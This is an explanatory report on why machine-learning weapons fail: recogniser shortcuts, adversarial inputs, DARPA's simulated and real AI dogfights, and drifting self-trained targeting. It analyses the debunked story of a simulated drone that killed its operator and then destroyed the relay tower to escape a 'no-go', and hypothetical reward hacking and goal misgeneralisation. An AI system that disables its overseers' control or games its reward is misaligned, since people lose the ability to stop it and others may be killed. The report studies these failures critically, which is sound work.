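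In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how well a classifier recognised wildlife at new sites, using 57,868 images from 20 automatic cameras in the American Southwest. They trained it on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. The kinds of animal were the same throughout. On images that contained an animal, the classifier was wrong 19 per cent of the time at familiar sites and 41 per cent at new ones.

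They also cropped the images so that little but the animal remained. Errors fell to 8 per cent at familiar sites and 20 per cent at new ones. Since the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites with most of the background gone, the classifier probably also depended on other things that varied between sites, such as the lighting and the type of camera. This would be a problem in a war, because engineers who suspect a shortcut and remove it may find that there are others.

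Their paper opens with an example that is more memorable but weaker, because it tests one commercial recognition service on only a handful of pictures. The service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "beach" but not "cow".

An object's orientation can cause the same problem. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles, on a plain background. They tested Inception-v3, a well-known Google image classifier at the time. It was right 83 per cent of the time when the objects were shown in common views, but when they were positioned and rotated at random, it labelled the median object correctly in only 3 per cent of images. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer to a wrong one.

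The 3 per cent figure exaggerates the problem for most uses, since the random poses included upside-down buses and objects so distant that they looked tiny. But a drone diving on a vehicle films it from odd angles, and the vehicle's size in the image changes rapidly. Root had told Scharre that people are harder to recognise than tanks because a tank looks like a tank even when it moves. That may be true only when the camera views the tank from a familiar angle.

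Inception-v3's median confidence score was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so a threshold would have rejected many of the errors. It would not have rejected all of them, because the 30 objects still received 797 different wrong labels with scores of at least 0.7. Alcorn and colleagues also found that 99.9 per cent of the poses that defeated Inception-v3 defeated AlexNet, an older classifier trained on the same images. Scharre's worry about identical copies therefore seems to extend to different models with the same training data. However, the overlap is weaker evidence for this than such a high figure would normally be, because AlexNet was a weaker classifier and would presumably have failed on most random poses anyway.

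### Inputs designed to deceive

An adversarial input is one designed to cause an error. Training adjusts the parameters to suit the images, but an attacker can keep the parameters fixed and adjust the image instead. If x is the image and f is the score of a wrong label, the attacker looks for a small change d that makes f(x + d) as large as possible. Alcorn and colleagues used the same method in part of their study, but adjusted the object's pose instead of the pixels.

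The changes can be too small for people to notice because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose, as a simplification, that a recogniser computes a raw score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adding up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker moves each one by only 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score. This raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. In the ambulance example, a gap of 2 between the raw scores was enough to produce a confidence of 0.84.

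*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes several such experiments. Laboratory classifiers, not weapons, mistook a school bus for an ostrich after researchers slightly altered the pictures. Other classifiers labelled a turtle as a rifle. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit.

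Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, summarise an explanation by Ilyas and colleagues of why a network would depend on patterns that nobody can see. Some of these patterns predict the correct label, even in images from other collections, so a network that uses them becomes more accurate. They are also easy to alter without visibly changing the picture. Engineers can train a network to ignore them, but it then loses some accuracy. Amoroso and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that no patches are available, since such training is a partial patch.

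An enemy soldier rarely has the access to a camera's data that he would need to alter individual pixels, but he can alter the object or the light, as in the projector experiment. Popular Science reports a cruder trick in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph sign and a Tesla accelerated to 85 mph. The marines found their tricks within a day, though nobody had told them how the detector worked. The obvious way to use such methods is to hide from the weapon, so that it fails to detect its target. Amoroso and colleagues are more concerned that an enemy could manipulate what a weapon detects so that it attacks its own side or civilians.

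Their remedy is a human operator, who would never mistake a bus for an ostrich. This works only if the operator looks at the picture rather than at a label on a map, and has enough time to do so.

### How much newer models have improved

The wildlife and pose experiments of 2018 are now dated. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on very large collections, in one case 3.6 billion Instagram images, were quite robust to unusual poses.

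*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 24 people in Finland. Each chose between two labels for pictures of everyday objects, some upright and some rotated. With unlimited time, people labelled 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects correctly. The best of five networks built only for vision got 70.1 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both text and images, got 97.7 per cent, while the GPT-4 and Claude models in the test did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

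The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them, which made the test somewhat unfair to networks. On the remaining rotated pictures, the best vision network scored 82 per cent, still well below the human result. When people saw a picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average. An operator who has a fraction of a second to veto a strike may therefore be a much poorer safeguard than Amoroso and colleagues hope.

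So at least one general model had almost closed this gap by 2024, for single objects on a blank background. Unusual surroundings seem to have remained harder. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on pictures that break the usual associations between objects. LLaVA-NeXT-8B identified the object correctly 19 per cent of the time, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 32 per cent, and one closed commercial model 43 per cent. The two named models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

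Aerial images are closer to what a weapon would use, and the recent results are worse. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for any object a user names in words. It scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best score was 0.53 on clean images of distinct objects and 0.12 on crowded scenes. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.12 means that about one detection in eight is right and the detector finds about one object in eight. Rewording the request, for instance by adding "aerial view of", did not help. According to the study, the detectors failed because they had learned from pictures taken at ground level, which show a car's wheels and a building's front, and neither is visible from directly above. The same explanation fits Simpson's missiles.

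When the researchers gave a detector only the classes present in each image, about three on average instead of 80, its performance improved 15-fold. A commander can't count on the same gain from loading only the three types of vehicle he expects to find, because he doesn't know in advance what will be there. The recogniser in the earlier example fired on an ambulance because its short list didn't include "ambulance".

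*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two standard detectors performed 30 and 50 per cent worse at detecting people in aerial images than in ground-level ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a person seen from high up may cover only a few pixels.

Engineers have made some progress in adapting vehicle detectors to new settings. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a project that included the US Army's research laboratory, used generative AI to produce labelled aerial pictures for training. This improved on ordinary training by 4 to 23 per cent on a standard measure of detection accuracy. Methods of this kind generally need at least some images from the new setting, even if nobody has labelled them in detail. Infrared cameras work at night but do not solve the problem. *RGB-to-IR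 image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes substantial shifts between and within collections of infrared drone images.

Many developers don't test their systems outside the training conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026), a paper on detecting landmines from drones and ground robots, says that very few studies in its field have tested detectors under explicitly changed conditions, although soil, shadows, season and camera height all vary. Detecting mines is also fairly easy in one respect, because a mine already on the ground doesn't respond to the detector.

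None of these studies tested a recogniser from a weapon in service. A small drone may also have to run its recogniser on an onboard chip, in which case results from a large model in a data centre don't apply to it.

### Training data for a war

Developers of driverless cars handle distribution shift largely by collecting more data. They can film as many pedestrians and traffic lights as they like. Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle are much harder to get. An army may have many overhead images but almost none from other viewpoints, because those were never useful before. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, but these differ from real ones, which creates another distribution shift.

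*Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2021), explains why war makes this worse. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Battlefields are harsh and changeable, and the enemy has an interest in corrupting the data. Popular Science gives the example of a camera trained in the glare of a desert test range that then has to interpret a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. In another example, an infrared sensor registers the heat of several radiators close together as people, which would create a false target and could lead to an attack on somebody's home.

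The title refers to failures that people know will happen but cannot identify beforehand. Soldiers can watch for a mistake that testing has revealed, such as a camera confusing trees with civilians, but if an error never came up in testing, they have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting. UNIDIR (2021) quoted Holland Michel as saying the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

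Only some failures are "unforeseeable". Simpson introduced his result with a sarcastic "What a surprise", and anyone with a list of the angles in the training data could have predicted trouble from directly overhead. An army could write such a list for every recogniser and refuse to use it outside those conditions. The list would have been less useful against the marines, because nobody thinks to record that the training data lacks somersaults until somebody has somersaulted past the sensor.

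### Rejecting unfamiliar input

Nobody can list every condition in advance, so an alternative is to add software that detects unfamiliar input and stops the weapon from acting on it. The simplest version rejects any detection with a low confidence score. This would have removed many of Inception-v3's errors but done little in Simpson's test, where confidence was high and accuracy low. Other versions measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, or run several recognisers and reject an image if they disagree. Recognisers that share training data may fail on the same image, but it would still be rejected if they gave it different wrong labels.

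Any such check makes errors. Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are unfamiliar, and the check rejects 90 per cent of the unfamiliar objects and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the familiar ones. It stops 45 of the 50 unfamiliar objects, a large gain in safety, but it also rejects 95 of the 950 familiar ones, so more than two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Users who keep losing good targets will want to relax the setting, and each time they do, more unfamiliar objects will get through.

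Williams and Yampolskiy describe another approach, a program called Pandora that learns from earlier failures to predict when an image-captioning system is likely to go wrong. It is therefore better suited to errors that have already appeared in testing than to the ones Holland Michel worries about.

Alcorn and colleagues objected that a self-driving car can't just reject an object it doesn't recognise, because it still has to avoid hitting it. A weapon searching for vehicles can hold its fire, and usually the only loss is a missed target. Rejection is therefore a better remedy for loitering munitions than for cars, provided that the designers make holding fire the default. It is a poor remedy for a system like Patriot, where the rejected object may be a missile about to hit the battery.

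Rejection also gives an enemy a new way to hide, since a tank covered in enough strange material might count as unfamiliar and escape attack. This error is safer for civilians, but an army that keeps missing enemy tanks this way may switch the check off.

The check would not have helped the robot if it examined only the objects that the detector had found, because the detector had found none. It also offers no protection when a familiar object appears in unfamiliar circumstances. The radar on the roof of Sharkey's hospital may look exactly like the radars in the training data, in which case software that looks for unfamiliar objects would let the attack go ahead.

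## Programs trained by reward: simulated dogfights and the drone said to have killed its operator

A recogniser produces only a label, and people write the rules that turn the label into an attack. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions itself. Engineers call such a program an agent, which here means only that it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. They put it in a simulation, let it try different actions and award points for certain outcomes, instead of showing it examples of correct behaviour.

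The agent acts according to its policy, a formula with adjustable parameters like those of a recogniser. At each step the policy takes in the state of the simulated world and outputs an action. The simulation then returns a new state and a reward, which is a number and may be negative. Training shifts the parameters so that actions that led to a high total become more likely. Most versions give later rewards less weight, so the total, or return, is:

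return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated fighter from Lockheed Martin that acted 50 times a second with a γ of 0.99. A point earned five seconds later was therefore worth about 8 per cent as much as a point earned immediately.

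An agent that starts with random actions may never earn a point in a dogfight, because it will rarely aim at a moving aircraft by chance. Developers can add smaller rewards for steps that experts consider useful (reward shaping). They can also start with easy tasks and make them harder, or have the agent fight stored copies of its earlier versions (self-play). In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) combined self-play with tasks of increasing difficulty. They warned that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended".

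### Five fights in August 2020

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where DeMay and colleagues work, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials for DARPA. Agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range, armed only with guns. On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, from the Maryland company Heron Systems, fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He lost all five fights. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* reports 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger.

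Heron's agent would turn towards its opponent at once, fly straight at it while firing, and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire their guns head-on. These rules exist mainly to prevent collisions, but a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may also fly into the wreckage.

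The Navy commander who wrote the War Zone article explained that few pilots would think of the shot in a real fight because they can't practise it. It would also be a poor choice for a human pilot, who would have about three seconds to aim and shoot while avoiding the oncoming aircraft. Banger began by fighting as he had been trained to, then adapted and survived longer in each round. In the last fight he avoided the early head-on attacks but still lost.

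### Why a head-on attack scored so well

Lockheed Martin's agent came second in the tournament, and it too beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5 to 0. Pope and colleagues' account of it includes the scoring that all the teams shared. The simulation did not model individual bullets. An aircraft inflicted damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the rate was:

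damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500, for d between 500 and 3,000

The damage formula depends on the distance between the aircraft but not on the direction of the attack. Suppose an agent closes head-on from 3,000 to 500 feet in three seconds and keeps its opponent in the cone throughout. The damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the total damage is 1.5. An agent that followed its opponent at a steady 1,750 feet would also inflict 1.5 in three seconds, but it would first have to get behind the opponent, which is the hard part of a dogfight.

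In a head-on attack, the opponent can shoot back. At 500 feet the cone is only about 17 feet across, so the side that aims better wins. The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and could correct their aim 50 times a second. No pilot has such perfect information in a real war (Aviation Today, 2020).

Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a collision or for flying through debris. An agent could do no damage from closer than 500 feet, so it gained nothing by going closer, but it also had no reason to turn away, whereas a human pilot would have risked being killed.

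Lockheed's agent switched between three policies, whose tactics depended heavily on the reward. The engineers rewarded one policy for getting behind the opponent. They rewarded the other two instead for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and these learned to attack "from all sides, including head on". The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the engineers also started the policies from different positions in training.

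A head-on attack was a good tactic in the simulated world, so Heron's agent had not misread anything. It is unclear how well the tactic would work outside the simulation. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told The Next Web (2020) that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

### Into a real aircraft

DARPA's contest was a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that put agents into a real aircraft. The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force converted for testing flight software. In the first flights, in late 2022, agents from four developers (named in DARPA 2023) flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot sat ready to take over. The first dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16 followed in September 2023, according to DARPA's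 *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, and that the team added these before flying a real aeroplane. The same magazine had written that Heron's agent stayed within the G-forces an F-16 can withstand. Both statements may be true, since an airframe has other limits besides G.

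The team also wrote safety rules into the software and sometimes revised the flight control code within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The agents flew defensively before they were allowed to attack. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In nose-to-nose engagements, the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, which is just over a second from a collision if that was their closing speed.

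Nothing went wrong, as far as the public record shows. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time but never needed to, and that DARPA says the agents broke none of the training rules. This is encouraging, but DARPA was judging its own programme, and 21 flights are not many. Even if pilots had to take over on one flight in ten on average, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of 21 flights without a takeover. The officials would not tell Defense One (2024) who won the dogfights, and said the purpose had been to find a safe way of testing such agents.

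Real flights are necessary partly because an agent can behave differently on another computer. When Pope and colleagues moved theirs to a different type of graphics chip, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth. The agent took 50 actions a second, so these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting off the last decimal places, but testing on only one type of chip would have missed the problem.

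The X-62A flights tested whether an agent could fly safely, which is only part of what a weapon has to do. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) notes that VISTA does not include real-world sensors, uncooperative adversaries or any mission other than air combat. The agents did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile, a task Patriot failed at in 2003.

The Air Force has larger plans for this technology. In 2024 it was adapting more F-16s as test aircraft under a programme called VENOM, and it expected to field more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, over the next decade. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, told reporters there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Certification would require much more than flying an agent safely with a test pilot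 ready to switch it off.

### The drone that attacked its operator

A more alarming story about reinforcement learning came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) reproduces his remarks as quoted on the society's blog. He described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final "go" or "no-go". The drone earned points for destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

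No such test took place. After the story spread online, the society added a correction on 2 June, quoted by PolitiFact, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied having run one. Full Fact had no details of where the thought experiment came from. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone has behaved.

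Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". Whether he is right depends on how the designers build the simulation. It would have to let the drone destroy the operator and the tower. The drone would have to attack them often enough in training, by chance or by planning, for the result to affect its policy. The simulation would also have to treat the operator's silence as permission.

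Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator would refuse permission for four of them.

| What the drone does | Silence means "go" | Silence means "no-go" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 6 |
| Kills the operator first, with a fine of 5 points | 5 | −5 |
| Destroys the tower first, with no fine | 10 | 0 |

With no penalty, killing the operator would also have earned 10 points in the first column. The penalty makes that a bad choice, but attacking the tower is still the best one. If silence means "no-go", obedience scores highest, and the drone has no reason to attack the operator or the tower. Hamilton's version is hard to follow on this point, because a drone that needed a "go" would have gained nothing by killing the only person who could give it one.

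The AlphaDogfight simulation could not have produced this behaviour, because it contained two aircraft and no operator to attack. A realistic simulation of a whole mission might produce it, though the designers could prevent this by making the drone hold fire when it loses contact with its operator. An enemy could then stop the drone from attacking by jamming its radio link, so a commander who worries about jamming may prefer the more dangerous setting, which lets the drone fire without contact.

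### A reward for silence

Hamilton's imaginary drone had a misspecified reward, meaning a training score that a system can raise by behaving in ways its designers did not want. Engineers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives another hypothetical example. Commanders want to reduce the enemy's presence in a conflict zone, so they task a system with minimising the gunfire it detects. The system begins to attack anything loud, including building sites and fireworks.

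Colijn and Podar give no figures, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose the system earns one point for each loud event it stops. It can spend four hours fighting gunmen and stop 20 gunshots, or spend one hour attacking a building site and stop 30 bangs from the machinery.

| Choice | Time | Loud events stopped | Points per hour | Points per hour with corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
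| Fight the gunmen | 4 hours | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack the building site | 1 hour | 30 | 30 | −30 |

Under the original reward, the building site is worth six times as much per hour as the gunmen, so training will favour attacking it. Over the whole four hours, the system could score 45 points instead of 20 by spending the first hour on the building site and the other three on the gunmen.

The corrected reward in the last column still gives a point for each gunshot stopped, but takes one away for each other sound stopped. The program now loses 30 points for an hour at the building site, so fighting the gunmen is the better choice. A smaller correction might have failed. With the original reward and a single 10-point fine for attacking a building site, an hour there would still have earned 20 points, four times as much as an hour of fighting.

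The corrected reward works reliably in a simulation because the software has the correct label for each sound. A real weapon would depend on a recogniser to identify gunshots. If the recogniser labelled 18 of the 30 bangs as gunfire, the site would appear to be worth 18 points minus 12, or 6 an hour, and would again look better than the gunmen. So a better reward can't make up for a poor recogniser. The corrected reward also leaves other loopholes, such as provoking the gunmen into firing more so that there are more shots to stop.

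Probably no one would build a system this crude, since an engineer who watched it bomb a simulated building site would change the reward at once. But that depends on the simulation including a building site. If it contained only gunmen and empty streets, a weapon that had learned to "stop loud noises" would earn the same points in every run as one that had learned to "stop gunfire", and the mistake would not appear until the weapon reached a town where people were working.

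### The coin at the end of the level

A correct reward can also produce the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, a system in new conditions pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

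Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. Once the agents were good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The intended reward, for getting the coin, and another possible reward, for getting to the right-hand end, favoured the same behaviour on every training level. More levels of the same kind could not have helped, because none would have distinguished the two rewards. The problem resembles a recogniser's reliance on a shortcut feature, except that the agent learns where to go. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" may also be easier to learn than "get the coin".

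The agents collected many coins, but apparently by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59 per cent figure might have thought that the agent was looking for coins and often failing.

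Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in an agent trained in a maze where the reward was a yellow line. When they tested it with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

Some researchers consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, and for weapons this seems right. A drone that becomes confused in new conditions may crash or miss. But if engineers train a drone to destroy a missile launcher, and the launcher is at the end of a road in every simulated run, the drone might fly skilfully along a real road, avoid the air defences, and destroy whatever is at the end, which could be a farm.

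In the game, putting the coin in a random place in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved performance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could then find it anywhere. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. Engineers training a weapon would have to guess which of the many regularities in their simulation would not hold in a war.

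More recent work on weapons has added tools and warnings but no comparable experiment. *Training Environment for High Performance* introduced Tunnel, an air combat simulation in which researchers can easily change what the agent observes, what it can do and what task it has. Such changes could expose a wrongly learned goal before flight. Colijn and Podar describe a hypothetical surveillance drone that should track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys because it interprets them as suspicious. This is a weak example of a wrongly learned goal, because the drone may have the right goal and be misidentifying the convoys. Engineers could check by giving the drone correct labels and seeing whether it still followed the convoys.

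### Keeping the good tactics and forbidding the bad ones

An air force might reply that unexpected tactics are one reason to have these systems, and that rules can exclude any that are too dangerous. The dogfights give this reply some support. Besides the head-on attacks, the Navy commander who analysed Banger's defeat was impressed by the agent's efficient use of speed and altitude and its ability to hold very tight turns, neither of which breaks a training rule. The last fight was a long turning contest at 9 G, which a pilot in a real aircraft could hardly endure, but Banger was on the ground, felt none of that force, and still lost.

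Even the head-on attack may make sense for an aircraft with nobody in it, because a commander who is willing to lose the drone may not mind if it flies into debris. Peter Singer, who writes about military robotics, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could be sacrificed to draw enemy fire away from human pilots.

In the AlphaDogfight scoring, an agent did no damage at distances below 500 feet, so a rule against going closer would hardly have reduced its score. But a ban on head-on gun attacks would have ruled out the main tactic of Heron's agent. If it had kept the tactic but broken off at 2,000 feet, the closest that the X-62A came, it would have inflicted only 16 per cent of the damage of a full pass at constant speed. Heron's agent won without having to follow the training rules. The X-62A did follow them, but its results are secret, so the public can't tell how much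 of the advantage remains under those rules.

Engineers can impose a rule by reducing the agent's reward when it breaks the rule, but this only discourages the behaviour. Each of Lockheed's three policies had learned separately not to fly too low, but Pope and colleagues also penalized the program that switched between them, because some combinations of safe policies could still take the aircraft too close to the ground. On the last day of the AlphaDogfight contest, one of the four finalists crashed three times. A separate system that overrides the agent is more reliable. F-16s already have such a system, which takes control when a human pilot is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several lives.

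An override can enforce a minimum altitude because instruments measure altitude. It can also confine the weapon to an area, which needs only a reliable position. But no instrument measures whether a vehicle is an ambulance or whether a loud bang came from a gunman, so a rule against attacking civilians has to rely on the same kind of recogniser that might misidentify them.

Designers also have to think of a tactic before they can forbid it. In Hamilton's story, the penalty for killing the operator left the tower unprotected, and a penalty for destroying the tower might have led to another tactic nobody had considered. Designers could avoid this by permitting only approved manoeuvres, but this would also exclude most of the tactics that no pilot had thought of, which were the reason for letting the agent experiment.

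## Weapons that go on learning after deployment

As of October 2026, there is no public evidence that any armed force uses a weapon that changes its own targeting model in the field. The systems in the last two sections had finished learning before their tests. If a weapon kept learning after its tests, the results would gradually go out of date.

Weapons that go on learning after deployment may exist, since armed forces keep the details of their weapons secret. In 2016, a post on the Oxford Politics Blog found no evidence of one in combat. A year later, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that machine learning in weapons had not got beyond experimental research. Machine learning has since reached the battlefield. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind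 front lines*, quotes a weapons expert who says that Ukraine's Hornet drone trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, though this training came before launch.

A loitering munition also gains little from learning in use, because it blows up with its target and has no later attack to improve. It could only learn while searching for a target or pass data to other drones. Learning in use makes more sense for a weapon that survives its attacks, such as an air-defence system.

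### Retraining between missions

Some advertising makes weapons sound as if they already learn in this way. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) says that Aegis, which links a US warship's radar to its weapons, "learns from every mission", but people make the updates. Someone downloads the data from a mission and sends them to the company's AI centre, where specialists process them and update the model's weights. This used to take weeks and now takes hours. The company and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ship and make the learning almost immediate, but in April 2026 that was still a plan.

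Ukraine collects new training data every day. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* cites the defence ministry's figure of more than 50,000 video streams a month from unmanned systems along the front. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* describes a platform that gives allies and companies constantly updated datasets, drawn from what the defence minister called millions of annotated images.

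Retraining can be much faster than this. In the summer of 2026, Lockheed Martin and the US Navy tested SensorMAX, a program that classifies underwater sounds, during an exercise off Hawaii (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Two helicopters dropped floating microphones to listen for an undersea threat. When operators identified a new target, they labelled its sound, retrained the model in less than five minutes and sent a small update to a helicopter in flight. SensorMAX is not an autonomous weapon, because it advises a crew and does not fire anything, but its model did change during a mission.

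In these cases, people control the training data and can test the new model before anyone relies on it, although a five-minute cycle leaves little time for testing. A weapon that learned by itself would update its model without either check.

### Two weapons, one day later

Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons at the University of Buckingham, gave the House of Lords committee an example of what might follow. A commander sends out identical weapons on a Tuesday. One goes behind a hill and another to the right flank. Each updates itself from its own experience, so by Wednesday they are "very different machines" and the commander no longer knows what each will do.

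Walker added that one weapon might have received a software update, and the commander might not know whether the one behind the hill had. Any weapon that gets updates by radio could have this problem, whether or not it learns in use, and it is fairly easy to solve because each weapon can report its version number. But a commander can learn little from the version number of a weapon that has spent a day learning, since no other weapon has the same parameters and nobody has tested them. Walker's example was hypothetical, and a day of learning might change the weapons only slightly, depending on how far each observation moves the parameters.

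Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, makes a similar point about training soldiers. Someone who can operate one howitzer can operate any other of the same model, but a soldier using a learning weapon would need to understand both how the model works and what that particular weapon had learned. In his hypothetical, a general sends 50 weapons of the same model to a war in the Persian Gulf. One of them had fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features. In Sana'a it detects a house with similar features, classifies it as a sniper's nest and fires a rocket-propelled grenade, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that glare from a glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper.

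Scherer was mainly concerned with who would be to blame. A commander is criminally responsible for such an attack only if he knew or should have known that it would happen, and the lieutenant in the example had given the same order to other weapons of this model without trouble. A human veteran could also apply the wrong lesson from an earlier war, but his officer could ask where he had served and explain how this city was different.

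Scharre worried that copies of a weapon would all fail in the same way. Learning after deployment might reduce this danger, because weapons that had learned different things would be less likely to fail alike. But an army with 50 copies would then have to test 50 weapons instead of one. If the weapons shared what they learned over a network, they would be alike again, and one wrong lesson would reach all of them.

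### Drift from unchecked labels

Training needs correct labels, and in the field there may be nobody to supply them. A weapon could instead train on its own classifications as if they were correct. The ambulance in the first section scored 0.84 as an armoured vehicle. If the weapon trained on that label, the score would rise, and the weapon would become more likely to fire on the next ambulance.

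The effect is easier to follow in a target profile with only one feature. Suppose a weapon identifies military lorries by their speed. It accepts any vehicle within 20 km/h of a mean of 60, so anything between 40 and 80. After each batch of accepted vehicles, it updates the mean:

new mean = old mean + 0.1 × (average speed of accepted vehicles − old mean)

Then shelling damages the road, traffic slows, and the accepted vehicles average 45 km/h. The first update moves the mean by 0.1 × (45 − 60), or −1.5, to 58.5 km/h. If the average stays at 45, the profile changes as follows.

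| Updates | Mean (km/h) | Speeds accepted (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 to 80 |
| 1 | 58.5 | 38.5 to 78.5 |
| 5 | 53.9 | 33.9 to 73.9 |
| 8 | 51.5 | 31.5 to 71.5 |
| 10 | 50.2 | 30.2 to 70.2 |

After ten updates the mean speed is about 50 km/h, and the lower limit has dropped from 40 to about 30 km/h, which admits slow civilian traffic. A tractor at 32 km/h was outside the profile at the start but is inside it from the eighth update. The upper limit has dropped too, so the weapon now ignores a military lorry at 75 km/h. Nothing corrects the error, because the weapon gets no feedback on which of the accepted vehicles were military.

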